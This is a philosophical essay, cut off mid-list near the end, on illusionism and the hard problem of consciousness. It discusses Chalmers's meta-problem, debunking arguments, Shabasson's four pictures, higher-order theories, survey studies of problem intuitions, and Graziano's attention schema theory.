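When jacktlab asked how anyone could know that qualia aren't functional, one commenter replied that a person might have been persuaded by an argument, and that almost nobody claims to observe that qualia are immaterial. This is true of many philosophers, but it isn't a serious problem for jacktlab because the arguments depend on the disputed judgement.

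Chalmers's argument about genes seems to depend on this judgement. The question of why the brain's functions are felt stays open only if being felt is something more than being performed, which functionalists deny. The philosopher David Papineau makes a similar complaint about Chalmers's 2018 wording of the hard problem, which asks how physical processes "give rise to" experience. Fire gives rise to smoke, which is a separate thing. But H₂O doesn't give rise to water, because it is water, and the books on Papineau's shelves don't give rise to his library, because they are his library. The wording therefore assumes that experience is distinct from the physical processes. Chalmers's 1995 question of why the performance of functions is "accompanied by" experience makes the same assumption, because a thing can't accompany itself.

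The philosopher Frank Jackson's 1982 argument also seems to depend on the judgement that experience is not a functional state, though less obviously. In it, a scientist called Mary knows everything that a book could teach about colour vision but has never seen red. Most people think that she would learn something when she finally saw it. Functionalists can agree, because seeing red puts her in a new state that she can afterwards recognise and remember. The argument counts against them only if she learns a fact about a non-functional quality, and it is hard to see what could support that claim except Mary's own judgement, or ours, that the quality isn't functional.

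So the arguments probably don't replace the judgement, but they show how much depends on it. They are powerful if the judgement is trustworthy.

### A caliper or a stuck thermometer

The realist with the equations also pointed to the number of experiences people have, and argued that while someone might be wrong about a card at the edge of vision, they are extremely unlikely to be wrong about every experience, including the ordinary ones.

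jacktlab replied with a story about astronauts driving a rover on Mars. Most of their instruments work well, but the temperature sensor always reads within a few degrees of 10°C, even when calculations suggest −50°C or −60°C. The engineer thinks that it is broken. The captain objects that they have been on the mission for 100 days, and asks how likely it is that the sensor has failed on every one of them. It is quite likely, if the sensor was broken on the first day.

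The captain's mistake is to treat the failures as independent. If the sensor had a separate one-in-ten chance of failing each day, the probability of it failing on all 100 days would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If it instead had a 5% chance of being broken from the start, it would have about the same chance of being wrong every day. Illusionists believe that a single feature of the brain makes people classify all of their experiences as non-functional, in which case a thousand such judgements would be no better evidence than one.

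The reader answered that introspection is more like a caliper with a small margin of error. It may not give the exact width of a piece of metal, but if it reads 9.7 cm, the width is close to that. The cases in the post had shown only that it is sometimes hard to tell red from black, or whether a taste has changed. None had revealed an experience that wasn't qualitative after all.

This describes most of the colour cases well. jacktlab's first few cards came out wrong in both directions, as readings from an imprecise instrument would. Anton's syndrome is closer to the stuck sensor, because patients keep reporting that they can see, whatever is in front of them. But it is rare and follows brain damage, so it shows only that introspection can get stuck, not that it normally is.

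The astronauts could also check their sensor against atmospheric calculations. Realists and illusionists don't agree on any independent way to check the judgement that experience isn't functional. People make the same judgement about pains, colours and smells, but that doesn't help, because we would expect it both if all of them were non-functional and if people would make the judgement whether or not it was true.

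### What the judgement is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Let the evidence be that a mind capable of reflection judges its own experience to be non-functional. The rule gives:

odds that the mind is non-functional, after the evidence = odds before × (chance that a non-functional mind would make the judgement ÷ chance that a functional mind would)

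A "functional mind" here is one whose experiences are nothing but functional states. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works, and nobody has measured such quantities.

Suppose the odds start out even, and a functional mind would judge itself non-functional 5% of the time, while a non-functional mind would do so 95% of the time. The judgement then multiplies the odds that the mind is non-functional by 95 ÷ 5, which makes them 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. If a functional mind would instead make the judgement half the time, the odds would be 1.9 to 1, or about 66%. If both kinds of mind would make it 95% of the time, the odds would stay even, and the judgement would be no evidence, however certain the person feels.

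The colour cases have only a small effect on the first figure. If some of them are real errors about experience, then introspection is not infallible, and we cannot set the figure at zero and treat the judgement as proof. But sometimes mistaking red for black in introspection does not make us likely to mistake every functional state for a non-functional one. If the cases raised the figure from 5% to 10%, the odds would drop from 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, and the judgement would still be strong evidence. To raise the figure close to 95%, illusionists need to show that some feature of human brains would regularly produce this particular mistake.

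The two sides also disagree about the odds before considering the evidence. jacktlab asks how non-functional qualities could affect a brain that looks mechanical and, if they don't affect it, how people could have justified beliefs about them. Someone impressed by these problems might start at 19 to 1 against such qualities. On the 5% figure they would end up at even odds, and on the 95% figure they would stay where they began. A realist reader replied that these are problems for physicalism, not for qualia, and would start from quite different odds. An illusionist reader described the resulting strategy as a pincer attack, in which illusionists first weaken the evidence from introspection so that even modest arguments against qualia are enough to favour illusionism. Illusionists need both steps, because showing that a judgement carries no evidence doesn't show that it is false.

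### Whether illusionists explain only beliefs

In *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*, the philosopher Hane Htut Maung (2023) turns this last point into an objection to illusionism as a whole. Maung accepts that "seeming" can mean judging, so illusionists needn't contradict themselves when they say that consciousness only seems to exist. But Maung argues that explaining why people judge that they are conscious doesn't show that they are wrong, because a belief can be true whatever caused it. Inferring that a belief is false from how it was caused is the genetic fallacy. For example, someone lost in a desert may believe there is water ahead only because they are thirsty, and there may really be water ahead.

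Maung is right that explaining the belief doesn't refute it. But a walker who discovers that thirst alone produced the belief has no reason left to expect water, and in a very dry desert should conclude that there isn't any. Most illusionists argue this way, from both the origin of the belief and the difficulty of fitting felt qualities into science. Maung agrees that the lack of justification is a real problem, and identifies it with what Chalmers in 1996 called the paradox of phenomenal judgement. The paradox is that psychologists should be able to explain, without mentioning consciousness, why people say they are conscious, which makes consciousness seem irrelevant to what people say.

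To solve the paradox, Maung uses the realist idea that a judgement can quote the experience it is about, and so contain it. A part doesn't cause the whole it belongs to, so the experience can justify the judgement without causing it. But a person with no phenomenal properties could make a judgement that had the same wording and effects but contained no experience, and would feel just as sure. Knowing that genuine judgements contain experiences therefore doesn't help anyone find out whether their own are genuine. *Dualism all the way down* (2022) defends a different solution for dualists who think that experiences are non-physical and cause nothing. On this account, the paradox appears only when dualists apply their dualism inconsistently, so they need a dualist theory of subjects and mental states as well as of experiences. This may well remove the inconsistency, but it is unlikely to appeal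 to anyone who isn't already a dualist.

Maung also argues that experiences and judgements can vary independently, using two examples from the philosopher Charles Siewert. In one, you look at a white box while the light bulb above it slowly turns from white to red. You go on judging that the box is white, although it now looks red to you. The example shows that the look of the box can change without a change in your judgement about its colour, but not that the look can change without a change in any representation, because you would also say, if asked, that the box looks red.

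The other example is harder for illusionists. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and can make correct judgements about things in front of them without visually experiencing them. Someone with very blurry sight may be able to judge no more about those things, yet still has visual experience. The difference can't lie in how much the two people judge about the world. An illusionist has to say it lies in how they represent themselves, since the person with blurry sight takes themselves to be seeing and the person with blindsight doesn't. That is a reasonable answer, but Maung would say it leaves out the most important difference, which is that the world appears somehow to one of them and not to the other. At this point both sides are relying on the judgement in dispute.

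### Shabasson's four pictures

Maung wants to separate experience from beliefs about it. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) argues that realists can neither separate the two nor join them. Shabasson calls a state experiential if it is like something for the person who has it. A cognitive state is the person's awareness of the experiential state and knowledge of what it is like. A realist could accept both states and hold that the knowledge can be mistaken, accept both and hold that it can't, accept only the experiential state, or accept only the cognitive state. Shabasson thinks all four views are incoherent.

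Suppose that there is both an experiential state and a cognitive state that presents it to you, and that the cognitive state can be mistaken. Shabasson imagines a chamber that rewires your brain for ten minutes. On one setting, you are in an experiential state of agony, but it seems to you to be great pleasure, and you come out with happy memories. On the other, you are in a state of pleasure that seems to you to be agony. Shabasson bets that you would choose the first. If so, you care only about the cognitive state, and the experiential state plays no role.

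Most people probably would choose it. But realists who allow some mistakes needn't allow mistakes this large. Shabasson treats knowledge as fallible if any misrepresentation is possible, but then tests it with a complete reversal. A realist can say that people may confuse pressure with a dull pain but could not mistake agony for bliss.

If the realist gives up the experiential state and keeps only the knowledge, that knowledge is not about anything. The thought "… is painful" has no subject. Shabasson considers whether the thought could be about itself, and replies that a thought that is painful to have would itself be an experiential state.

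A realist could instead say that the experience exists but that we don't know about it. Shabasson responds with an example adapted from Frankish. Before a knee operation, a surgeon offers you an old anaesthetic that stops the pain from occurring, or a new one that lets it occur but stops you from ever becoming aware of it. Shabasson says that you couldn't tell them apart, so you couldn't care which you received, and that a pain nobody could care about isn't like anything for anyone. Shiller, who thinks that people may have vivid experiences that introspection can't reach, would presumably prefer the old anaesthetic. The example will convince someone who rejects hidden qualia.

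On the last picture, which most defenders of acquaintance accept, there are both experiential states and knowledge of them, and the knowledge can't be wrong. Shabasson argues that nobody could then define an experiential state without circularity, because part of what makes something an experiential state would be that its owner knows it is one. This is like defining a cow as anything that Prince Charles knows to be a cow, an example from the philosopher J. A. Burgess. To check whether the prince knows that Wendy is a cow, you must first find out whether Wendy is a cow, which by this definition depends on whether the prince knows that she is.

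This argument fails against many realists. If a god necessarily existed and knew everything, there could never be a cow that the god didn't know to be a cow, yet zoologists could still define cows by their anatomy and ancestry. Likewise, a realist can say that experiences have some nature of their own that always brings knowledge with it, without including that knowledge in the definition. The circle is a more serious problem for Giustina and Kriegel, who assume that an experience is reddish because it represents itself as reddish. They need to explain what "reddish" means there without mentioning the representation again.

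Shabasson concludes only that illusionism is probably true. He concedes that consciousness might be real but beyond human understanding, and that cleverer beings might have a coherent theory of it. He doubts that we would recognise their theory as being about consciousness, since it would contradict our deepest intuitions about experience. A realist who defines experience by examples, such as pains and tastes, could reply that the theory would be about those examples whatever it said about them.

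### Creatures that make no such judgements

A newborn baby doesn't judge that its experience is ineffable. Maung argues that the baby is still conscious, and that illusionists can't explain its consciousness away as an illusion because the baby has no beliefs about its consciousness that could be wrong.

Babies, who don't introspect their pain, would be a serious objection if illusionists thought that being in pain meant being under the illusion. Most illusionists can say instead that a hungry or hurt baby is in a functional state that grips its attention and makes it cry. An adult who introspected a state like that would misrepresent it as having a felt quality, but the baby doesn't introspect it. Similarly, Frankish says that there is something it is like to be a bat, if this means that the bat responds to the world in its own distinctive way, but that the bat can't introspect well enough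 to know what it is like. Adults believe that the baby's hunger also has a felt quality because they extend to babies what they judge about themselves, so the baby is not separate evidence for realism.

The baby creates a difficulty for the anaesthetic example because it seems to lack knowledge of what its pain is like, yet clearly minds being in pain. Shabasson's "cognitive state" covers both a simple awareness that makes a creature care about its pain and the knowledge that the pain is like something. The anaesthetic example shows at most that pain requires this simple awareness. Realists and illusionists can both accept this while disagreeing about what the creature is aware of.

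One commenter thought that functionalists would have to say that cameras see. jacktlab accepted that a camera has a kind of perception. It responds to light and colour, as human sight does, but it has no attention, object recognition or introspection. On this view, whether to call it "experience" is a matter of definition. jacktlab added that a realist who thinks qualia are private can't be sure that there is nothing it is like to be a camera.

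The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a test for consciousness in artificial systems. As Shabasson describes it, a system that was puzzled by consciousness, and thought it ineffable or non-physical, would give evidence of being conscious. Shabasson notes that failing the test would be little evidence against consciousness, since dogs and young children would fail it too. Passing it would be strong evidence for consciousness only if systems without phenomenal consciousness rarely became puzzled in this way, and realists and illusionists disagree about how often they would.

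### When a higher-order state makes a state conscious

Illusionists think a higher-order judgement misdescribes an experience, whereas higher-order theorists think a higher-order state makes the experience conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, start from the principle that a mental state is conscious when you are suitably aware of yourself as being in it. The awareness has to seem direct, so learning from a friend that you are jealous doesn't count. On the version they prefer, the awareness is a usually unconscious thought that you are, for example, seeing red or feeling pain.

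Suppose that three people each have the thought that they are seeing red. One is in the visual state that red things normally cause, another is in the state that green things normally cause, and the third is in no visual state at all. According to Weisberg and Rosenthal, it is like seeing red for all three. On their view, the higher-order thought determines what the experience is like, and any error is about the sensory state. This reverses the suggestion that experience is infallible and only higher-order judgements err.

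Weisberg and Rosenthal think such errors happen. They cite experiments on change blindness in which people were aware of an object as it had looked before a change, despite evidence that their visual systems had registered the change. Critics find the case of the third person absurd, because a state that doesn't exist can hardly be conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that Macbeth is in a sense aware of a dagger that isn't there. They add that the thought is never about nothing, since it is always about the person who has it. This also answers Shabasson's complaint that knowledge without an experiential state would have no subject, because the subject of "I am in pain" is "I".

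Higher-order theorists are nevertheless realists of a sort. They say that there is something it is like to see red, which consists in being suitably aware of oneself as seeing red. An illusionist could accept nearly all of their psychology and object only that it describes how people come to think there is something more. Babies are also a problem for the higher-order theory, arguably a worse one than for illusionism, because the theory implies that a baby that couldn't have higher-order thoughts would have no conscious pain. Defenders reply that these thoughts are rarely conscious and so needn't be very sophisticated.

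The higher-order thought that makes seeing red conscious is different from the judgement that seeing red is not a functional state. The thought occurs automatically whenever somebody consciously sees red, whereas many people don't make the judgement until they hear about the hard problem. A higher-order theorist can therefore hold, as Weisberg and Rosenthal do, that the thought determines what the experience is like and that the judgement is false. People are hardly ever aware of their higher-order thoughts, so the character of an experience seems to belong to the experience itself. The thoughts may also compress or leave out much of what the senses register, which makes experience seem simple and hard to describe. Weisberg and Rosenthal conclude that people would find consciousness mysterious even if the higher-order theory were true.

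If they are right, a functional mind with human-like introspection would often judge itself to be non-functional, and the first figure in the Bayesian example should be high. Their account is still an outline. It explains why an experience might seem simple and immediate, but many things seem simple without seeming beyond functional explanation. Being awake, for example, seems simple to most people, and few conclude that it is more than a functional state.

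## The zombie that says it is conscious

A zombie copy of David Chalmers would have written *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. Its neurons would have fired just as his did, and it would have typed that no account of the brain's functions explains why they are accompanied by experience. It would also have insisted, wrongly, that it was conscious. Many philosophers doubt that zombies are possible, but the paradox of phenomenal judgement doesn't require them to be, because physical causes also seem enough to explain what real people say about consciousness.

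Illusionists can turn this into a debunking argument, which attacks a belief by way of its origins. Richard Joyce, for instance, argued in 2006 that evolutionary pressures gave people their moral beliefs, and concluded that those beliefs are not justified. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, sets out a similar argument about consciousness, although he rejects it:

1. Something independent of consciousness correctly explains people's beliefs about consciousness.
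2. If something independent of consciousness explains those beliefs, they are not justified.
3. So people's beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Step 2 rests on the idea that if people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, they could be right only by luck. But an unjustified belief may still be true, as with the thirsty walker in the desert, so illusionists must also appeal to the difficulty of fitting felt qualities into science. Chalmers thinks debunking arguments are the best ones illusionists have, and he says that if he were a materialist, he would be an illusionist.

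### The problem about the problem

Step 1 assumes that such an explanation exists, though nobody has yet produced one in full. Chalmers calls this task the meta-problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. He wants to explain "problem intuitions", which are dispositions to judge, for example, that brain processes can't explain experience, that experience isn't physical, that Mary learns something when she first sees red, or that zombies are conceivable.

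The explanation has to be topic-neutral, meaning it can't use the word "consciousness" or related words such as "qualia" and "subjectivity". Saying that people find consciousness puzzling because they notice that it is puzzling would break this rule. A topic-neutral explanation can refer to neurons, computations, evolution, or the way a system represents itself. The intuitions need rewording too, because the judgement that consciousness is hard to explain mentions consciousness. Chalmers suggests replacing it with something like "we have special properties that are hard to explain", a judgement that a zombie might also make.

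Chalmers counts the meta-problem as an easy problem because it concerns what people say and do, but nobody has solved it. A solution has to explain why pains and colours puzzle people so much more than beliefs do. Any intelligent robot would need to keep track of its own internal states, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because people keep track of their beliefs too. Somebody who notices that they believe Canberra is in Australia doesn't usually wonder how a brain could produce that belief.

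Even a complete solution needn't refute realism. A scientist might explain someone's behaviour by describing the computations in their brain, without mentioning the neurons that cause the behaviour by carrying them out. Chalmers thinks consciousness might similarly carry out the processes that a topic-neutral explanation describes. Even someone who believed in an immaterial mind could accept such an explanation, provided that the mind performed some definite computation, because the explanation would describe the computation without saying what performed it.

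### What "independent" has to mean

Chalmers answered both premises in 2018 and returned to the subject in *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020), after other philosophers had commented. Against step 1, he distinguishes beliefs from intuitions. A topic-neutral account would explain why people are disposed to say certain things, but he thinks a genuine belief about an experience partly consists of that experience, so nothing independent of consciousness could fully explain the belief. This reply has the same weakness as Maung's answer to the paradox, because a zombie would be just as sure of its own belief.

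Chalmers rejects step 2, arguing that acquaintance justifies people's beliefs about consciousness, whatever caused them. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that acquaintance can support a belief.

His best reply is that "independent" can mean several things. An explanation might be independent of consciousness in any of these ways:

- It doesn't mention consciousness.
- Everything it mentions could have existed without consciousness.
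- Consciousness does no causal work in the processes it describes.
- Consciousness neither makes up those processes nor consists of them.

A neuroscientist could explain why you believe there is a table in front of you by describing only your brain. The same brain activity could occur if you were hallucinating. Your belief is still justified if a real table caused the activity. So the first two kinds of independence don't make a belief unjustified, and step 2 is plausible only for the last two. But a solution to the meta-problem would establish only the first kind, and perhaps the second if zombies are possible. It wouldn't show that consciousness plays no part in producing our beliefs about it.

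This reply works particularly well for physicalists. If pain is a brain process, and that process makes people say they are in pain, then pain is part of the explanation for what they say, whether or not the explanation uses the word "pain". The debunking argument is strongest against the view that consciousness is non-physical and has no effects. But illusionists can make a narrower argument against any realist who thinks pain is more than a functional state. Even if pain causes people to talk about pain, its supposed non-functional nature may not cause them to call it non-functional. If the brain's organisation would produce that judgement anyway, the judgement is poor evidence that pain has such a nature.

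Realists can also argue in the opposite direction, from the claim that people obviously have phenomenal experiences to the conclusion that illusionism is false. Chalmers has put the argument this way. Philosophers call it Moorean because G. E. Moore defended common sense similarly. Kammerer argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that defenders of the Moorean argument can't show that its starting claim has the support it needs. The argument also begs the question when used to answer debunking, as Strawson admits of his own argument.

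### A lucky match

Chalmers admits to some discomfort even after his replies, and he turns it into a second argument for illusionism. If something independent of consciousness explains people's problem intuitions, it seems that the intuitions could be correct only by coincidence. That is hard to believe, so they are probably incorrect. His first two replies don't help here, because this argument is about whether intuitions are correct by luck rather than whether beliefs are justified.

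A dualist can say that laws of nature link experiences to brain processes, so the match between what people feel and what they say is no accident. But it then seems lucky that the laws are as they are. Different laws might have made everybody a zombie, or given people pleasure where they now feel pain, without changing anything they said. Chalmers prefers the view that consciousness carries out the processes behind people's reports. Even on this view, it seems lucky that consciousness, rather than something else, carries them out. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch suggests that experiences are causal powers by nature. If only experiences could have the effects they have, there would be no luck to explain.

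Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness & Coincidence*, questions whether the mere possibility of zombies makes the match between consciousness and people's reports of it lucky. The possibility of hallucination doesn't make it a coincidence that people are usually right about tables, which suggests that the possibility of zombies doesn't make this match lucky either. But someone who suspects a hallucination can touch the table or ask a friend. Nobody can similarly check whether consciousness accompanies their own reports of it, so the worry is harder to dismiss. Physicalists who identify experiences with brain processes avoid the problem, since on their view there are not two things that happen to match.

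### Red carnations and imaginary yogis

Balog, a physicalist who believes in phenomenal consciousness, denies in *Disillusioned* that the meta-problem has a topic-neutral solution. She allows that problem intuitions can perhaps be reworded without mentioning consciousness, but argues that a full explanation of them would have to refer to consciousness or something closely related, such as acquaintance.

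She imagines someone who abhors bright red carnations but likes all others. Offered a bright red one, they say, "I don't want this carnation in my house." Although the sentence doesn't mention colour, an explanation that ignored colour would wrongly predict the same reaction to a pink carnation. Similarly, an explanation of why people say "we have special properties that are hard to explain" must identify what is distinctive about experience, or it will predict puzzlement about states that puzzle nobody.

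Balog also imagines yogis who can directly detect some of their own brain states. The yogis don't feel these states and admit that they don't know exactly what the states are. Balog says that the yogis' concepts of these states would work almost exactly like our concepts of experience, but the yogis would see no hard problem. She concludes that only consciousness, or acquaintance with it, can explain the difference.

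The examples show that an explanation must be specific, but not that it must mention consciousness. We could explain the dislike of red carnations by the wavelengths of light they reflect, without using the word "red". The yogis also differ from us in a way that seems functional. They say they don't know the nature of the states they detect, whereas many people think they know exactly what pain is just by having it. An illusionist can say that the two kinds of brain represent their own states differently, and that this explains why only one produces puzzlement. Balog would reply that no functional description captures the sense of being acquainted with something, which may be true, but the yogi example doesn't prove it.

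If Balog is right, illusionists lose the first premise of the debunking argument and can't solve the illusion problem, because they can't appeal to real phenomenal properties to explain why people believe in such properties. Physicalism would survive. Balog thinks a neuroscientist could in principle explain every brain process involved in puzzlement, but not in terms that matched the way people think about their puzzlement. She later argued in *The Abolition of Phenomena* (2023) that strong illusionism is wrong on a priori grounds and that it undermines the moral concerns of the people who hold it.

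### Papineau's explanation

Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, agrees with Chalmers that explaining the intuitions is the key to understanding consciousness, but disputes where they come from. For over twenty years, Chalmers had traced the hard problem to the fact that nobody can deduce what a person feels from a physical description alone. Papineau is surprised that Chalmers doesn't list this as a possible explanation of the intuitions, but thinks it would be a bad one. Many other facts seem to resist deduction from physics without perplexing anyone, and philosophers can't agree on whether consciousness is special in this respect. Something so subtle is unlikely to be what puzzles ordinary people.

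Papineau thinks people start out as dualists. They are already convinced that the mind and the brain are different things, so they wonder how one produces the other. On this account, consciousness exists, but people have false beliefs about it. That would make strong illusionism unnecessary, since a materialist who believes in felt pain can reject the dualist intuitions just as easily.

Chalmers disagrees, arguing that the hard problem arises as long as there is something it is like to be us. Someone who accepts this but denies that experience is intrinsic, ineffable or non-physical still has to explain why there is something it is like. Papineau answers that Chalmers treats two problems as one. The first consists of dualist intuitions, which materialists can reject as mistaken. The second is that nobody can deduce feelings from physics, which materialists can accept while denying that it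 makes feelings non-physical.

Papineau has a good case against the claim that only strong illusionists can respond to the hard problem. But he leaves open why people start out as dualists, which he acknowledges needs further investigation. Illusionists could reply that introspection makes people dualists.

White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that such investigation will settle much. Dualists, physicalist realists and people who deny consciousness can all explain why people report a hard problem. White argues that nobody can tell which explanation is correct without first taking a side on the hard problem. White is probably right about the theories as a whole, but psychologists can still find out how common the intuitions are and who has them.

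### How many philosophers see a problem

A zombie says whatever its human original says, so a zombie copy of someone who had never found consciousness puzzling wouldn't claim to find it puzzling either. Chalmers provisionally assumes that problem intuitions are widespread, but he accepts that this is an empirical question and that a full solution should also explain why some people lack them.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the latest large survey of philosophers, about 62% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem, and about 30% rejected it or leaned against it. About 37% thought zombies conceivable but impossible, 24% thought them possible, and 16% thought them inconceivable. Among theories of consciousness, about 33% favoured functionalism, 22% dualism, 13% the view that experiences are identical to brain states, 8% panpsychism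 (the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature) and 5% eliminativism, the option closest to strong illusionism.

Many philosophers must therefore think there is a hard problem without being dualists. On the more general question about the mind, 52% favoured physicalism and 32% rejected it. Chalmers gives the figures from the previous survey, in 2009, as 56% and 27%.

### The robot that sees red

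In 2010, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery gave the same surveys to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. The surveys described a human or a simple robot that picked out a red box or received an electric shock, and asked whether it saw red or felt pain. *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (Díaz, 2021) reports that both groups said the human saw red and felt pain. Most of the philosophers denied that the robot did either. The other participants generally agreed that the robot saw red but tended to deny that it felt pain.

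Philosophers put seeing red and feeling pain in the same category because there is something it is like to do each. Sytsma and Machery inferred that ordinary people don't have this category and care more about whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. If they are right, most people lack the concept that philosophers use to state the hard problem. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the study across cultures and also concluded that the concept isn't widespread.

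Critics reply, quite plausibly, that people may take "seeing red" to mean only detecting red, which a robot with a camera can do. Chalmers had already suggested in 1996 that words for sensations, such as "pain", bring feeling to mind more readily than words for perception, such as "see". He also points out that people don't need a general concept of phenomenal consciousness to be puzzled. They might wonder how a brain could produce pain, or whether someone else's green looks like their red.

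### Asking people about pain and the brain

Díaz asked people more directly whether brain activity could explain pain. He chose pain because earlier research suggested that it was the experience most likely to puzzle them. He recruited all of his participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. In the first three studies they rated their agreement from 1 to 6, and he counted any rating above 3 as agreement:

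| Participants | What they read first | Agreed that brain activity fully explains pain | Agreed that pain is just brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Findings linking kinds of pain to activity in one brain region | 81% | 79% |
| 64 | The same findings, a shorter version, or nothing | 81% | 77% |
| 60 | A text saying that the relation between pain and brain activity was controversial | 47% | 57% |

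The first group also answered similar questions about water and H₂O. Their agreement that H₂O fully explains the properties of water averaged 4.38, the same as for brain activity and pain.

Díaz asked the third group to explain their answers. Among those who denied that pain is just brain activity, 15 people (a quarter of the whole third group) gave reasons that at least one coder classified as a problem intuition, such as that pain is more than neural activity. The same number said, in effect, that the science was inadequate, and a few people gave both kinds of reason. The coders didn't agree well, and Díaz warns against drawing strong conclusions from their classification.

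In a fourth study, 119 people rated statements on both sides, including the claim that brain activity cannot explain what it is like to feel pain. Overall, 41% leaned towards there being a problem, 48% leaned against it, and 11% were exactly in the middle. People who thought the scientific findings were good or complete were less likely to see a problem. Neither how reflective people were nor how much they attended to their inner lives made a significant difference. Díaz concludes that problem intuitions aren't widespread, and that people who have them are doubting the science rather than noticing anything special about consciousness.

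The first three studies make it hard to believe that nearly everyone finds pain impossible to explain physically. But 41% is a large minority, and people's answers depended heavily on what they had just read. Those who agreed that pain is just brain activity may have had the opposite intuition but deferred to science.

Díaz's second conclusion is less well supported. His test of attention to the inner life asked people, for example, whether being in touch with emotions is essential and whether they can feel close to someone in silence. A person could say yes to both without having thought about what pain is like. The test of reflection used trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place, so it measured whether people resist a hasty answer, not whether they think carefully about their minds. People might also rate the science poorly because they already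 believe that pain is more than brain activity. Díaz looked for evidence of this, but he relied on the same questions about emotions.

Other work is similarly mixed. Díaz describes a 2018 study in which Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo asked whether science would someday fully explain various phenomena. People were more doubtful about phenomena that involved subjective experience, but for most of these the average answer was still that science would succeed. In *Zombie Intuitions*, Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma found that people's judgements about physical duplicates without consciousness changed when the description called them "zombies" rather than "duplicates". They think the word's ordinary associations influence people even when the description rules those associations out. In *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, Chalmers (2020) maintains that most people have problem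 intuitions, or at least that most reflective people in the modern West do.

### If the mistake is learned

Machery goes further than most of this evidence. According to the Mind Chat podcast episode *Is the 'Hard Problem of Consciousness' Nonsense Invented by Philosophers?*, he thinks academic philosophers invented the concept of phenomenal consciousness. If so, the hard problem may rest on a mistake people learn from a theory rather than one they make through introspection.

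It would be awkward for illusionists if most people lacked the intuition that phenomenal properties are real. Frankish calls this intuition potent, and if introspection misrepresents everyone's experience in the way he describes, we would expect most people to have it. The lines in the Müller-Lyer figure, for comparison, look unequal even to people who have never studied geometry. If only people who have met certain arguments have the intuition, the mistake is more like the one that Place blamed in 1956 on a bad theory of what people report. The hard problem could still be a mistake, but "illusion" would be a misleading name for it. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine raises a related difficulty, which is that proposed solutions to the meta-problem don't fit well with the possibility that some people have no problem intuitions at all.

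Realists face a similar difficulty. If people are directly aware of qualities that no physical process could explain, it is surprising that so many of them readily say pain is just brain activity. A realist can reply that people know how pain feels without having thought about whether it is physical, and that the answer becomes clear only on reflection.

Illusionists can say something similar. Perhaps introspection presents pain to everyone as a simple quality, but people judge that it isn't a functional state only when they compare it with what they know about brains. Kammerer's "sparse" illusion works like this, since the brain leaves out information and people draw the wrong conclusion. This account fits the surveys better than an illusion that makes everybody a dualist. But it weakens the second premise of the misclassification argument, because the belief that experience isn't functional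 would then rest partly on introspection and partly on an inference that illusionists would have to criticise separately.

### Wanting to be understood

In *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) suggest a cause that is partly innate and partly cultural. They think that humans evolved a strong desire to make others understand their inner states, and invented mime, art and language to do it. Apes that have learned to use symbols mostly use them to get things, and don't make up new ones for their feelings. Fernando and colleagues also cite Oliver Sacks's account of Joseph, a deaf boy who started school at eleven without any language. He could draw and play tic-tac-toe, but he couldn't grasp the idea of a question. They argue that without words or other shared symbols, nobody could form the concept of qualia.

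Language can convey only a tiny part of what the senses take in. Fernando and colleagues estimate that the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second, whereas someone reading at 238 words a minute takes in about 190 bits per second. They call this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but their figures differ by a factor of more than 50,000. People want to convey a whole experience and always fail. They then feel that any explanation of the experience leaves something out, because no explanation can give it to another person.

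This explains well why experiences seem ineffable, and it is close to Dennett's point about the torn Jello box. It explains much less well why they seem non-functional. You can't describe a friend's face well enough for a stranger to draw it exactly, but you don't conclude that the face isn't physical. A desire that nearly everyone has also can't explain by itself why only some people find consciousness puzzling. Those people may also need to have met the idea that physics can't explain whatever they can't put into words.

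Fernando and colleagues are not strong illusionists. They reject Dennett's view that there is nothing more to seeing pink than judging that something is pink, and they believe that experience is much richer than any judgement about it. An illusionist could still use most of their account by taking this richness to be the amount of information the senses process.

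## A brain that describes its own attention in simplified terms

A wish to be understood may explain why experiences seem impossible to put into words, but illusionists also have to explain why experiences seem non-physical. The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano has been developing one explanation, attention schema theory, since 2011.

The brain takes in more than it can process fully, so signals compete for influence over what a person remembers, decides and does. Attention is this competition. A sudden flash can win it automatically, but the brain also has some control over it. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain controls attention better by using a simplified model of it, just as it uses a model of the body to guide an arm. This model, the attention schema, tracks where attention is and where it is likely to go next. It contains nothing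 about neurons or synapses, because the brain doesn't need those details to direct attention. Graziano thinks that people's claims about inner awareness come from this model, and that awareness seems non-physical because the model leaves out the physical mechanism.

### From an apple to "I am aware of it"

Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, describes how a man called Bob sees an apple and then talks about it. Light from the apple reaches Bob's eyes, and his visual system builds a model of a round, red object. The model is simplified, because the apple reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths that the brain compresses into one colour. Other parts of the brain turn this information into concepts and then speech, and Bob says that there is a red apple in front of him.

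Bob then adds that he has a subjective experience of the apple. The visual model can't be the source of this claim, because it contains information only about the apple. Graziano argues that Bob's brain must also contain information that represents him as having an experience, or he could neither believe that he has one nor say so. Blood flows through Bob's brain in an intricate pattern, for example, but he can't report the pattern by introspecting, because his brain doesn't make that information available to thought. On Graziano's theory, the claim about experience arises like this:

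1. Signals from the apple win the competition, so Bob is attending to the apple.
2. His attention schema represents this, without the mechanism, as "a mind vividly possessing something in the moment".
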